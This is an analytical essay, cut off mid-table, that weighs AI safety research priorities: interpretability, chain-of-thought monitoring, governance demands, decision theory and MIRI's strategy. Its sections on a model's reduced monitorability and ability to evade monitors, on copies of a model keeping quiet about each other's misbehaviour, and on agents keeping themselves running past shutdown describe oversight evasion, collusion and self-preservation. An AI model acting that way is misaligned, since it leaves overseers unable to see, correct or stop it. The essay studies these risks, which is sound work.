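In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues), an interpretability study that compares language models with the human brain. It starts from the theory that a small part of what the brain processes enters a "global workspace", where a person can talk about it and reason with it. The rest runs automatically. For example, people plan a shopping trip deliberately, while other brain circuits adjust their posture without their noticing (Anthropic, *A global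 workspace in language models*, 2026).

The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in a language model. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives ∂*y*/∂*h*, which here show how much each part of a model's output *y* would change if each internal activation *h* changed slightly. The lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the concepts that a model is poised to put into words (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They located it in a band of intermediate layers and report that it has all five properties they expect of a workspace.

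This could help with unrecognised misalignment. If a model has to use its J-space to plan a deception, an investigator might be able to read the plan before the model acts on it. But most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space, and a harmful tendency could be automatic, like a person's posture. A funder would also want to know how often investigators using the lens can find hidden aims that were planted in models as a test. Finding a workspace in today's models does not show that an investigator could catch a more capable system that was trying to avoid detection.

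Anthropic invited outside experts, including the neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, to comment on the study, and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and that the study changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it is closer to peer review than to independent replication. The question in their title, whether Anthropic's model Claude is conscious, is also separate from whether it is dangerous.

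### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another AI system read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing this monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI designed 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

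The method depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Critch and Krueger had described how this can fail in an older kind of system, whose plain-language explanations did not always match how it made decisions. They warned that training a system to give convincing explanations could amount to training it to deceive.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning that Astra's reasoning reveals less about any misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra scored significantly below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths. According to Forkast, the score for controllability, or how far a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought, rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model with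 this control can also keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning, though Forkast calls the higher score an improvement.

In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it does unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

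Astra's lower rate of violations is good news, but it doesn't show that overall risk has fallen. Expected harm also depends on how often people use a system and how much damage each violation does. If violations became half as common but ten times as damaging, expected harm would be five times as high. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so the damage from a violation may well have grown.

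Astra's loss of monitorability came with a change in design, which shows that a safety method that works on today's models can stop working when developers build the next ones differently. An ordinary language model passes each piece of text through its layers once before producing the next piece. Astra's looped design repeats some of this processing internally, which allows more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. OpenAI released Astra despite saying that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research.

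### Would companies do the work anyway?

One objection to ranking technical AI safety first is that companies will pay for much of it themselves, because customers don't want products that misbehave. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most aligned in the world and mentions large investments in alignment. Critch made a similar point in 2020 about preference learning and about research on robustness, which keeps systems reliable when conditions change. Technology companies need robustness to release products at all, and advertisers have long wanted to model people's preferences. An outside researcher in these areas may only bring forward results that companies would have paid for a little later. Critch put both areas at the bottom of his list for helpfulness against existential risk.

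The reply is that companies have much less reason to pay for safety that their customers don't notice. Critch uses research on side effects as an example. Customers complain if a company's AI system botches their task, and the company may be sued if the system harms other people. But if the harm arises from the interaction of several companies' systems, it's hard to say who is responsible, and Critch thinks such cases get too little legal attention. Most research on side effects in 2020 dealt with botched tasks. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Critch says that existential risk is most likely to come from harms to outsiders. Companies also have less reason to pay for monitorability, since a customer can be fully satisfied with a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

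This objection reduces the value of additional research, but it doesn't make the field unimportant. Suppose that misaligned systems account for half of Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI, or five percentage points, and that companies would remove three of those points on their own. Both the half and the three points are invented for illustration. Additional research could then remove at most two points, so a funder has to ask which part of the work companies will neglect. In 2020 Critch considered interpretability fairly neglected and recommended it, although he expected companies to take it up during the decade because it would help them develop products.

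### Does safety work speed up deployment?

A more serious objection is that safety research can make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Critch argues that progress in alignment helps companies release powerful systems earlier, which leaves less time to negotiate international treaties on their use. He concludes that alignment research, as people then defined it, was generally unhelpful for existential safety except as education for the researchers.

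Christiano thought this conclusion depended on an assumption about how companies decide when to release a system. If they release it as soon as it is reliable enough, better safety research changes only the release date. But if they weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, better research also makes the released system more reliable.

To calculate the difference, suppose reliability improves by *a* points a year, speed improves by *b* points a year, and a new research result immediately adds *d* points of reliability.

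- With a fixed standard of reliability, release comes *d*/*a* years sooner and the system is no more reliable.
- With a fixed total for reliability and speed, release comes *d*/(*a* + *b*) years sooner and the system is *db*/(*a* + *b*) points more reliable.

If *a*, *b* and *d* are all 10, then under Critch's assumption the system arrives a year earlier and is no safer. Under Christiano's, it arrives six months earlier and is five points more reliable. Critch replied that reliability outweighs other factors so heavily in real deployment decisions that he felt it was roughly correct to treat it as the only one. He added that he didn't think robustness research had much direct value, but that he wasn't telling people to fear it for shortening timelines.

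OpenAI's release of Astra gives some support to Christiano's picture. Astra was less monitorable than Sol, so OpenAI did not hold monitorability to a fixed standard and evidently accepted less of it in return for other things. But monitorability is not the kind of reliability that customers pay for, and one release can't show how companies generally make such tradeoffs.

*ARCHES* describes other ways safety work could backfire. Competing developers may race harder if they believe they can control what they are building. Methods that work on weak systems may create false confidence about strong ones. Better interpretability tools could let engineers build more complex systems, and the tools could then fail on the systems that matter most. Critch and Krueger discuss possible side effects for each of their 29 research directions, and say the document would have been very empty if they had included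 only directions without possible harms.

These dangers are a reason to choose projects carefully. A test that shows a system is unsafe can delay its release, while a method that makes it more obedient may bring release forward. Christiano's reply also applies here, because earlier release is a drawback to weigh against the benefit of a safer system. The net effect could be good or bad, depending on how much reliability the research adds and what people would have done with the extra time.

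### Making a demand achievable

A safety method also achieves nothing if developers don't use it. After Astra's release, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He pointed out that even if OpenAI went no further with less legible designs, other companies might. A company that keeps its models' reasoning legible may fall behind one that doesn't, so showing developers how to keep it legible doesn't give them a reason to do so.

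Critch's main argument for technical research addresses this problem. He thinks the research helps mostly by "anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling governance demands". A governance demand is social or political pressure for AI technology to have, or avoid, some effect on society. For example, people might demand that AI be fair, or that it not lead to human extinction. This pressure can come from the public, governments or a company's own employees, and it differs from what customers ask for when they buy a product.

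According to this argument, legislators and professional bodies rarely impose a requirement that looks technically impossible. If the necessary methods are ten years of research away, a large company can say that nobody could comply, and may sincerely believe it. That claim is harder to defend if the methods are one year away, and harder still if they already exist. A company that meets the requirement also provides evidence against competitors who say it can't be met. Researchers can therefore make a future law more likely by anticipating what people will demand and publishing honest progress towards it before the political debate begins. Critch asked them to look 10–30 years ahead and warned against exaggerating how complete a solution is, because false claims would make it harder to establish what is possible.

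He considered this the most important work a computer scientist could do for existential safety. Research on fairness and interpretability already met existing demands. He expected a later demand for ways to keep many AI systems answerable to society as a whole, and thought that computational social choice, which designs algorithms for making group decisions, would help meet it. Interpretability could also let competing companies or countries verify how each other's AI systems work, which might allow them to make treaties that neither side would otherwise trust.

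On this account, the 13 monitorability evaluations are useful even if OpenAI's next model does badly on them, because a regulator can't require monitorability without some way of measuring it. Sol's higher scores show that a more legible model is possible, but not that a developer could make a model as legible as Sol and as capable as Astra, or what this would cost. A company opposed to such a requirement would raise both points.

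Doubt about technical feasibility is only one of the things that stop governments from acting. Research showing that companies can meet a proposed requirement therefore helps most when opponents of the requirement mainly argue that they can't. It does little against a company that admits it could comply but doesn't want to pay.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan objected that Critch too readily assumed that governance demands are good. Existing companies sometimes capture their regulator and use the rules to keep out competitors, and people who know little about an activity may regulate it badly. Filan wanted researchers to support only legitimate demands. But he agreed that letting many more people make demands of AI companies would probably reduce existential risk, since almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may judge a company's technology with less bias than its staff.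 Critch, who had praised the European Union's data protection law, replied that he valued it for starting a process in which governments have a say in what companies' systems may reason about.

### One user, many users

Alignment research usually considers one AI system and one person or organisation that gives it instructions. Critch says about half his motivation for writing the 2020 essay was his concern that solving this problem would not be enough. He and Krueger argue that an arrangement with one system and one user would not last. Once one person can safely delegate important tasks to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own. Soon many systems will be acting for many people, and research on a single system and its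 user won't show how all these systems and people affect one another.

In the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, interactions between competing investors' automated trading systems caused prices to collapse suddenly, though each system could have been doing what its owner wanted. *ARCHES* describes a more extreme scenario, in which automated companies gradually take over mining, manufacturing and other industries until they can sustain an economy without people. People then have nothing to trade and little influence, while the companies' pollution or use of resources makes the Earth uninhabitable. Nobody has planned this outcome, and no single developer is responsible for it.

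Critch expects well-aligned AI to spread quickly, because its developers will face economic and political pressure to sell it. He thinks society would then become too complex and fast-moving for people to oversee, and that algorithms would have to help govern other algorithms. He thinks it would be a mistake to let future AI systems design this form of government, because people would no longer understand the subject well enough to check the designs.

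Critch and Krueger acknowledge that people may manage without new technical methods. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Christiano is also more optimistic and thinks companies and governments could use aligned AI within their existing structures, while AI systems that represent individual people could take part in markets or democracies. If society becomes too complicated to follow, AI systems could help people understand it and defend their interests. This would also depend on aligning each system with its user.

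Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society safer, and may hasten a destructive outcome. He wants developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, so that people other than the user can see what the systems are doing and whether it is fair. Otherwise, he expects disputes over these questions to cause political instability and competition.

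Even if Critch is right, it isn't clear that computer scientists should do most of the remaining work. Christiano thinks improving institutions is among the most important things anyone can do, but that it mostly won't look like AI research. Sammy Martin, a commenter, replied that experiments on groups of AI agents might reveal a harmful form of coordination that a specific new regulation could prevent, and that institutional reformers might not discover this on their own.

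Christiano suspected that most of his disagreements with Critch came from different estimates of how large the various risks are. Critch thinks an existential catastrophe is more likely to come from other problems than from individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. If he is right, even a perfect solution to alignment would leave much of the danger. We can't test his view by studying single models such as Claude and Astra, because the interactions that worry him begin only when many systems are in use.

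## What is the case for decision theory?

Many of the AI systems that people use will be copies of one another, because a company that has trained one model can run many instances of it at once. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that copies undermine the usual concept of a single agent interacting with the world. If developers shut down the original system, the shutdown may not reach copies on other machines.

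Philosophers developed decision theory mainly for humans, who have no exact copies and whose minds nobody can read like a program. A powerful AI system could face choices that no human has faced, and a bad rule for making them could do enormous damage. This is why some people came to think that decision theory bears on the risk of extinction. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) cites the computer engineer Wei Dai, who argued that research on decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures might cause AI systems to fail.

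### Two copies of one program

Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each copy must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and each aims only to maximise its own score. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal consequences. One copy's choice has no causal effect on the other's, so CDT treats the chance that the other copy cooperates as a fixed number, *p*. Cooperating is worth 2*p* points on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 2*p* + 1. Defecting is one point better whatever *p* is, so both copies defect and get 1 point each.

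Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by how well things can be expected to go given that one takes it. A copy's own choice is strong evidence about what the other copy does. If *q* is the chance that the two choose alike, the expected score is 2*q* for cooperating and *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, for defecting. Under EDT, a copy should therefore cooperate whenever *q* is above 75%. If the copies choose alike 99% of the time, the expected score is 1.98 points for cooperating and 1.02 for defecting.

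Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. Both machines compute the same function, so they must get the same output. Each copy gets 2 points if that output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so FDT recommends cooperating.

Defenders of CDT argue that defecting earns an agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the other copy does. Defenders of FDT reply that nobody can hold the other copy's choice fixed while changing this one's, just as two working calculators can't give different answers to the same sum. The cooperators' higher score doesn't settle the dispute, because a defender of CDT can say that the game rewards an irrational disposition.

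EDT and FDT agree here but can disagree elsewhere. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, under EDT, one should not smoke, because smoking is evidence that one has the gene. Smoking is permissible under CDT and FDT, because neither the act nor the decision function that produces it can affect whether one has the gene.

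FDT also covers cases where an agent has already learned how things turned out. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it pays $10,000 to anyone who it predicts would hand over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and it asks for the $100. Paying now gains nothing, but a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between people at MIRI and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explains that an agent following Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless" theory would refuse to pay, and that FDT-style theories replaced it. One of these is Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009, under which an agent does whatever it would have committed to before observing anything.

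Cooperation between copies can be good or bad for AI safety. Copies that manage traffic in different cities should probably cooperate. But suppose a developer offers each of two copies a reward for reporting the other's misbehaviour, with the same scores as in the game above and "cooperate" meaning "keep quiet". Copies that choose as CDT recommends will inform on each other, while copies that choose as FDT recommends will keep quiet. A developer who relies on one copy to check another therefore needs to know how they choose.

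### Programs that read each other's code

Two AI systems that aren't copies of each other might also cooperate if each can read the other's code before acting. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against one whose code differed by a single space. A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

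When both programs work this way, each one's choice depends on the other's, which looks circular. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this apparent circularity. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of S exists and the programs search long enough, both will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so it can also prove S, and both programs will find the proof and cooperate.

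Rice and Manheim list this "Löbian cooperation" among the results of MIRI's kind of research. Nobody can yet read a large neural network in the way the proof requires, so the proof shows what is possible in principle and does not predict what today's models will do.

### Three claims for the research

People have defended this research with three different claims, which need different evidence:

1. Its results will go into the design of AI systems.
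2. It removes confusion that would mislead other research.
3. It teaches researchers to question their assumptions.

An old description of MIRI on a donation site supports the claim about design. It says MIRI prefers "precisely specified decision algorithms" to methods whose results nobody understands, and would rather have an equation that defines general intelligence than an impressive "code kludge". Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim distinguish this from the more ambitious aim of predicting roughly what any agent will do, however its developers made it. That would require understanding every kind of agent, whereas building a safe one requires understanding at least one kind of system. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended the work as a way to predict agents in general, although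 John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, did.

Some recent work does use ideas about agency to design AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) identifies intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness as properties of agents, and proposes a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. One part would generate causal theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would ideally handle uncertainty by the rules of probability. This is still a research plan, and it draws more on probability theory than on the dispute between CDT and FDT.

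MIRI's staff more often said that they wanted to remove confusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, wrote that puzzles about decision theory reflect gaps in people's understanding of what good reasoning is. Soares expected a better understanding of how agents reason to help with many problems at once, including deception and unstable goals, rather than to fix any single fault. Demski doubted that there is one true decision theory, but thought safety work was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused. Yudkowsky compared the situation to building a Moon rocket without having invented calculus.

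Demski and Scott Garrabrant set out many of these puzzles in *Embedded Agency*, which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about. One puzzle is how an agent should reason about options it doesn't take. Suppose a robot at a fork in the road runs a deterministic program that will send it left. To compare the two roads, it has to work out what would happen if it went right, which it could do only if its hardware failed. A robot that reasoned like this would expect to break down on the right-hand road, and would go left even if its destination lay to the right. People avoid this mistake without trying, but it's hard to write down a general rule for avoiding it. FDT needs such a rule, because it requires an agent to work out what would follow if a function gave an output that it doesn't give.

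Dai goes further and says the hard part of AI safety is mostly philosophical. He disliked the name "control problem" because it suggests something engineers can solve bit by bit, like controlling an aircraft. He could easily imagine a machine that is very good at achieving goals but unable to solve philosophical problems, so he thought it unsafe to assume people could leave the philosophy to AI. If he is right, a field made up almost entirely of engineers has a serious gap. But even a machine that can't do philosophy could help philosophers by checking proofs and finding relevant papers.

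The copies example supports the claim about assumptions because it exposes the easily overlooked assumption that other agents' choices have nothing to do with one's own. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy draws a parallel with late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so committed to the idea of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the substance supposed to carry light. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but never accepted its final step. The commenter estimates that only 10 to 20 people have developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them share basic assumptions.

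Critch, too, rated agent foundations higher for what it teaches researchers than for its direct help. But studying foundations doesn't reliably protect people from bad assumptions. A critic commenting on MIRI's communications strategy says that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write the first general AI by hand and mocked the neural-network approach that later succeeded. This is an opponent's account, but MIRI's stated preference for an equation over a kludge gives it some support.

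### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that developers train modern AI systems and so have no way to build a theory of choice into them. Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, gave two examples of theories close to MIRI's work, AIXI (a mathematical definition of an ideal agent) and Solomonoff induction (an ideal method of prediction). Neither seemed to him to have been applicable to real systems. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case no elegant theory will describe it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise for anyone to build on.

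Defenders can reply that a theory may help people understand systems that were not designed to follow it. For example, whether copies of a model keep quiet about each other can matter even if no developer programmed functional decision theory into the model. This is a good reply, but developers can also test this by putting two copies in that situation. Theory is most useful where experiments are too dangerous, or where a system might behave differently because it recognises the test.

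Another objection is that the work is too slow. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the *Embedded Agency* agenda "highly speculative" because it first needs breakthroughs on very old puzzles about self-reference. The paper instead uses established mathematics to design a safety layer that lets people force an agent to switch itself off. FDT has also struggled to gain traction in academic philosophy. Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, published his referee's report on a paper about FDT as *On Functional Decision Theory*, to explain why it has struggled and why he thinks it is wrong.

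*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only two company papers on "safety by design", a category that includes agent foundations. So companies neglect the field, but they may have correctly judged it unpromising. The commenter who wrote about the ether replies that conceptual progress often looks like no progress until it suddenly succeeds, as with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. That is a reason to keep a few people working on foundations, but no one can tell in advance whether they will succeed before a deadline.

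Better theory could also strengthen harmful agents. Dai gave the risk of advancing AI capabilities as one reason he had stopped working on decision theory, and a proof that programs can cooperate might one day help AI systems cooperate against people. This concern conflicts with the objection that the theory is irrelevant to real systems, since irrelevant theory can't make them more capable, but a funder who isn't sure which objection is right has to allow for both. The same knowledge could also help developers prevent collusion, so the net effect depends on who would use it first.

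Rice and Manheim point out that it is much harder to show that this research should come first than that it has some value. To put it first, one must believe that AI safety matters, that research on machine-learning systems is unlikely to succeed, and that theory can help. Someone optimistic about machine-learning research could still support some work on foundations as part of a portfolio. MIRI, which was pessimistic about machine-learning research, eventually became just as pessimistic about its own research.

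### How MIRI changed its priorities

MIRI has changed its priorities several times since 2000, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts in the organisation's 2024 strategy update:

| Period | Main priority |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, in the belief that it would also be more moral |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
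| From 2013 | Agent foundations |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications |

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was writing about the engineering work, and MIRI's agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years. But MIRI (2024) says it began scaling back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021. It still tried some new ideas, such as offering more than $1 million in November 2021 for a dataset to train models to show more of their inner workings. It closed that project in May 2024, as Harlan Stewart reports in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

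In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It now thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

Two of its premises had changed. MIRI now thought it had less time for research, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI also found the public and policy makers much more willing to listen than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's site for a week, and at a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

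MIRI was still at least as worried about misaligned AI as before. It wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. As an invented example, suppose MIRI had once given alignment research a 5% chance of success and a political halt 1%, and then changed these figures to 1% and 2%. Policy would then rank first, though it would still be very unlikely to succeed.

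Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new order of priorities. She thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards, and suggested that people with experience in agent foundations could contribute theoretical frameworks. She also expected that, over the next one to three years, persuading decision-makers at AI companies would have more impact than regulation.

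The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for over a month and was asking readers to fund his research directly.

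One reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that could be done during it. A pause is valuable mainly because people can use the extra time, so it complements research on foundations. A MIRI staff member answered that the organisation's leaders still sponsored some alignment research but had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought people should use the time to enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

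MIRI's decision is some evidence against decision theory, because its leaders knew the research well and had spent years defending it. But the decision also depended on how soon they expected powerful AI and on their view that alignment is extremely hard, which many other researchers don't share. Someone who expects powerful AI to take another thirty years could accept everything MIRI reports about its own progress and still think the research worth funding.

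By the end of 2025 MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of alignment research, according to MIRI (2025). It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which was now largely governance work. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt development.

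Donors supported the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. These donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter from June, introduces a daily news service about AI and mentions six new papers by the governance team.

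MIRI's priorities were the same in autumn 2026. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and AI systems caused a series of incidents, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun. It also published a memo warning policy makers that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running without people, so that nobody could simply shut down one that had gone rogue.

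## What can the study of history contribute?

In June 2013, before MIRI turned to policy, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked an outside researcher, Jonah Sinick, to find out how well people in the past had planned for events decades away. MIRI was doing mathematics for machines that might not exist for decades, and a critic could fairly ask how anyone knew so early what would help.

Researchers can use history to test whether early action on a distant danger can work, to estimate how often some kind of effort succeeds, and to inform decision makers who already reason by analogy. One well-documented case can show that early action is possible. Estimating a success rate, such as how often scientists who warn a government get their way, requires many cases. An official who wants a Manhattan Project for AI, for example, mainly needs to know what happened in the original project.

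### Planning decades ahead

In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) published their emails, as they had promised before they knew what they would find. Muehlhauser began with the hypothesis that it is very hard to improve a specific event in the distant future through targeted action today, because the action may have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If so, MIRI's mathematics was a poor bet, and broad work such as improving institutions was a better one. Muehlhauser suggested the first historical cases. Sinick judged how good each forecast had been, how people had responded, and whether people preparing for AI could learn anything from the case.

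Many people remember *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population and resource use, as a failed prophecy of doom. Before reading it, Sinick thought its four authors, all about 31 or younger, had missed the obvious point that people replace a scarce resource with another. He counted the book as evidence against MIRI, whose staff were similarly young, and considered the case closed. After Muehlhauser asked whether the authors had really missed this point, Sinick read the book and found that they discuss it at length. Their main claim is also conditional: if resource use keeps growing exponentially, society will probably collapse by 2100. Sinick concluded that many critics and defenders had misrepresented the book, and that none of its significant predictions had turned out wrong, though a claim about 2100 could hardly have failed by 2013.

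Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, made a good forecast that could have led to bad decisions. In the 1890s he worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, and scientists still use his equation. But he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. Most people ignored him, but if they had burned more coal to help humanity, they would probably have done harm.

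The mathematician Norbert Wiener believed that, without countermeasures, automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Sinick judged in 2013 that little of this had happened, though it still might. He thought Wiener had relied too heavily on one big idea and had not changed his mind much as evidence came in.

Sinick set most of the other cases aside. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated that nuclear power plants would have one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of operation, and the Three Mile Island accident came after only about 500. But the study did not cover that type of reactor, and it made many small technical predictions rather than a few important ones. Sinick could not connect plans to win the Cold War decades later with how it ended. He thought most cases of scientists concealing their discoveries had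 little relevance, since concealment rarely delays progress for long. Just establishing whether China's one-child policy did more good than harm would have taken many hours of research.

The most striking story came from Lant Pritchett, who told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Ford Foundation had set up a think tank in India ten years before the country's 1991 financial crisis. By his account, the think tank seemed to achieve nothing until the crisis, when people it had influenced steered India's recovery, a benefit he put in the trillions of dollars. This would be an excellent example of broad work succeeding, but Sinick found no source or contact who could verify it.

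MIRI published a summary after these few cases and drew no confident conclusions about its main questions. Arrhenius, Wiener and *The Limits to Growth* all made forecasts, but Sinick found no one in these cases who carried out a targeted plan because of a forecast. The cases therefore test foresight but barely test Muehlhauser's hypothesis about action.

### Szilárd's patent, secrets and letter

Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, studied people who had acted to reduce a risk. She started with Leo Szilárd, whose secret patent Sinick had dismissed because the danger seemed too obvious for foreseeing it to count as a real prediction. MIRI's *New report* summarises her findings and warns that nobody had independently vetted them.

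Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb, and arranged for the British government to keep the patent secret. Grace found that the patent didn't keep the technology secret or interest the military, and that it was unclear which of these Szilárd had intended. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd was trying to get the British authorities to fund the research and never thought a patent would stop the Germans.

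Other physicists had good reasons to ignore Szilárd. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission, so his patent depended on a reaction that no one had seen, and he wanted to begin his search with iridium, far from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". But when scientists announced fission in early 1939, his earlier thinking had left him better prepared than anyone to see that it might produce a chain reaction.

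Leó Szilárd asked physicists not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. American, British and Danish scientists agreed, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. According to MIRI, this paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, and the secrecy campaign largely ended. Grace thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though they may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

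A voluntary agreement of this kind fails if even one member breaks it. If ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, and they decide independently, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will keep it. But the campaign got physicists used to having papers checked for security before publication, and Wellerstein says this system gradually developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

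Popular accounts, such as Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, also credit Szilárd with persuading Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and say the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that the letter prompted Roosevelt to create an advisory committee on uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

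Wellerstein traces the acceleration to a British report of 1941, which concluded that the United States might be able to build a bomb without great difficulty. The committee's chairman did not share the report. A British emissary came to find out what had happened to it and convinced Vannevar Bush, a leading administrator of American wartime science. Bush then took control of the research and sped it up. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come later without Einstein's letter, though he admits this is speculative. Someone who believes the popular story will overrate the effect of one well-placed letter. In Wellerstein's version, the decisive step was getting a technical finding to an official who had the power and the will to act on it.

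### The Asilomar conference

Scientists sometimes cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as proof that they can foresee and prevent dangers in their own field. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a common gut bacterium. Another scientist objected, and Berg stopped. A year later, new methods made it possible to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and everyone complied. The conference ended the halt and recommended safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of its funding.

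In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked how closely these events resembled preparations for advanced AI. With help from Alexander Berger of GiveWell, she chose six features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) applied the same features to Szilárd's patent.

| Feature | Asilomar | Szilárd's patent |
|---|---|---|
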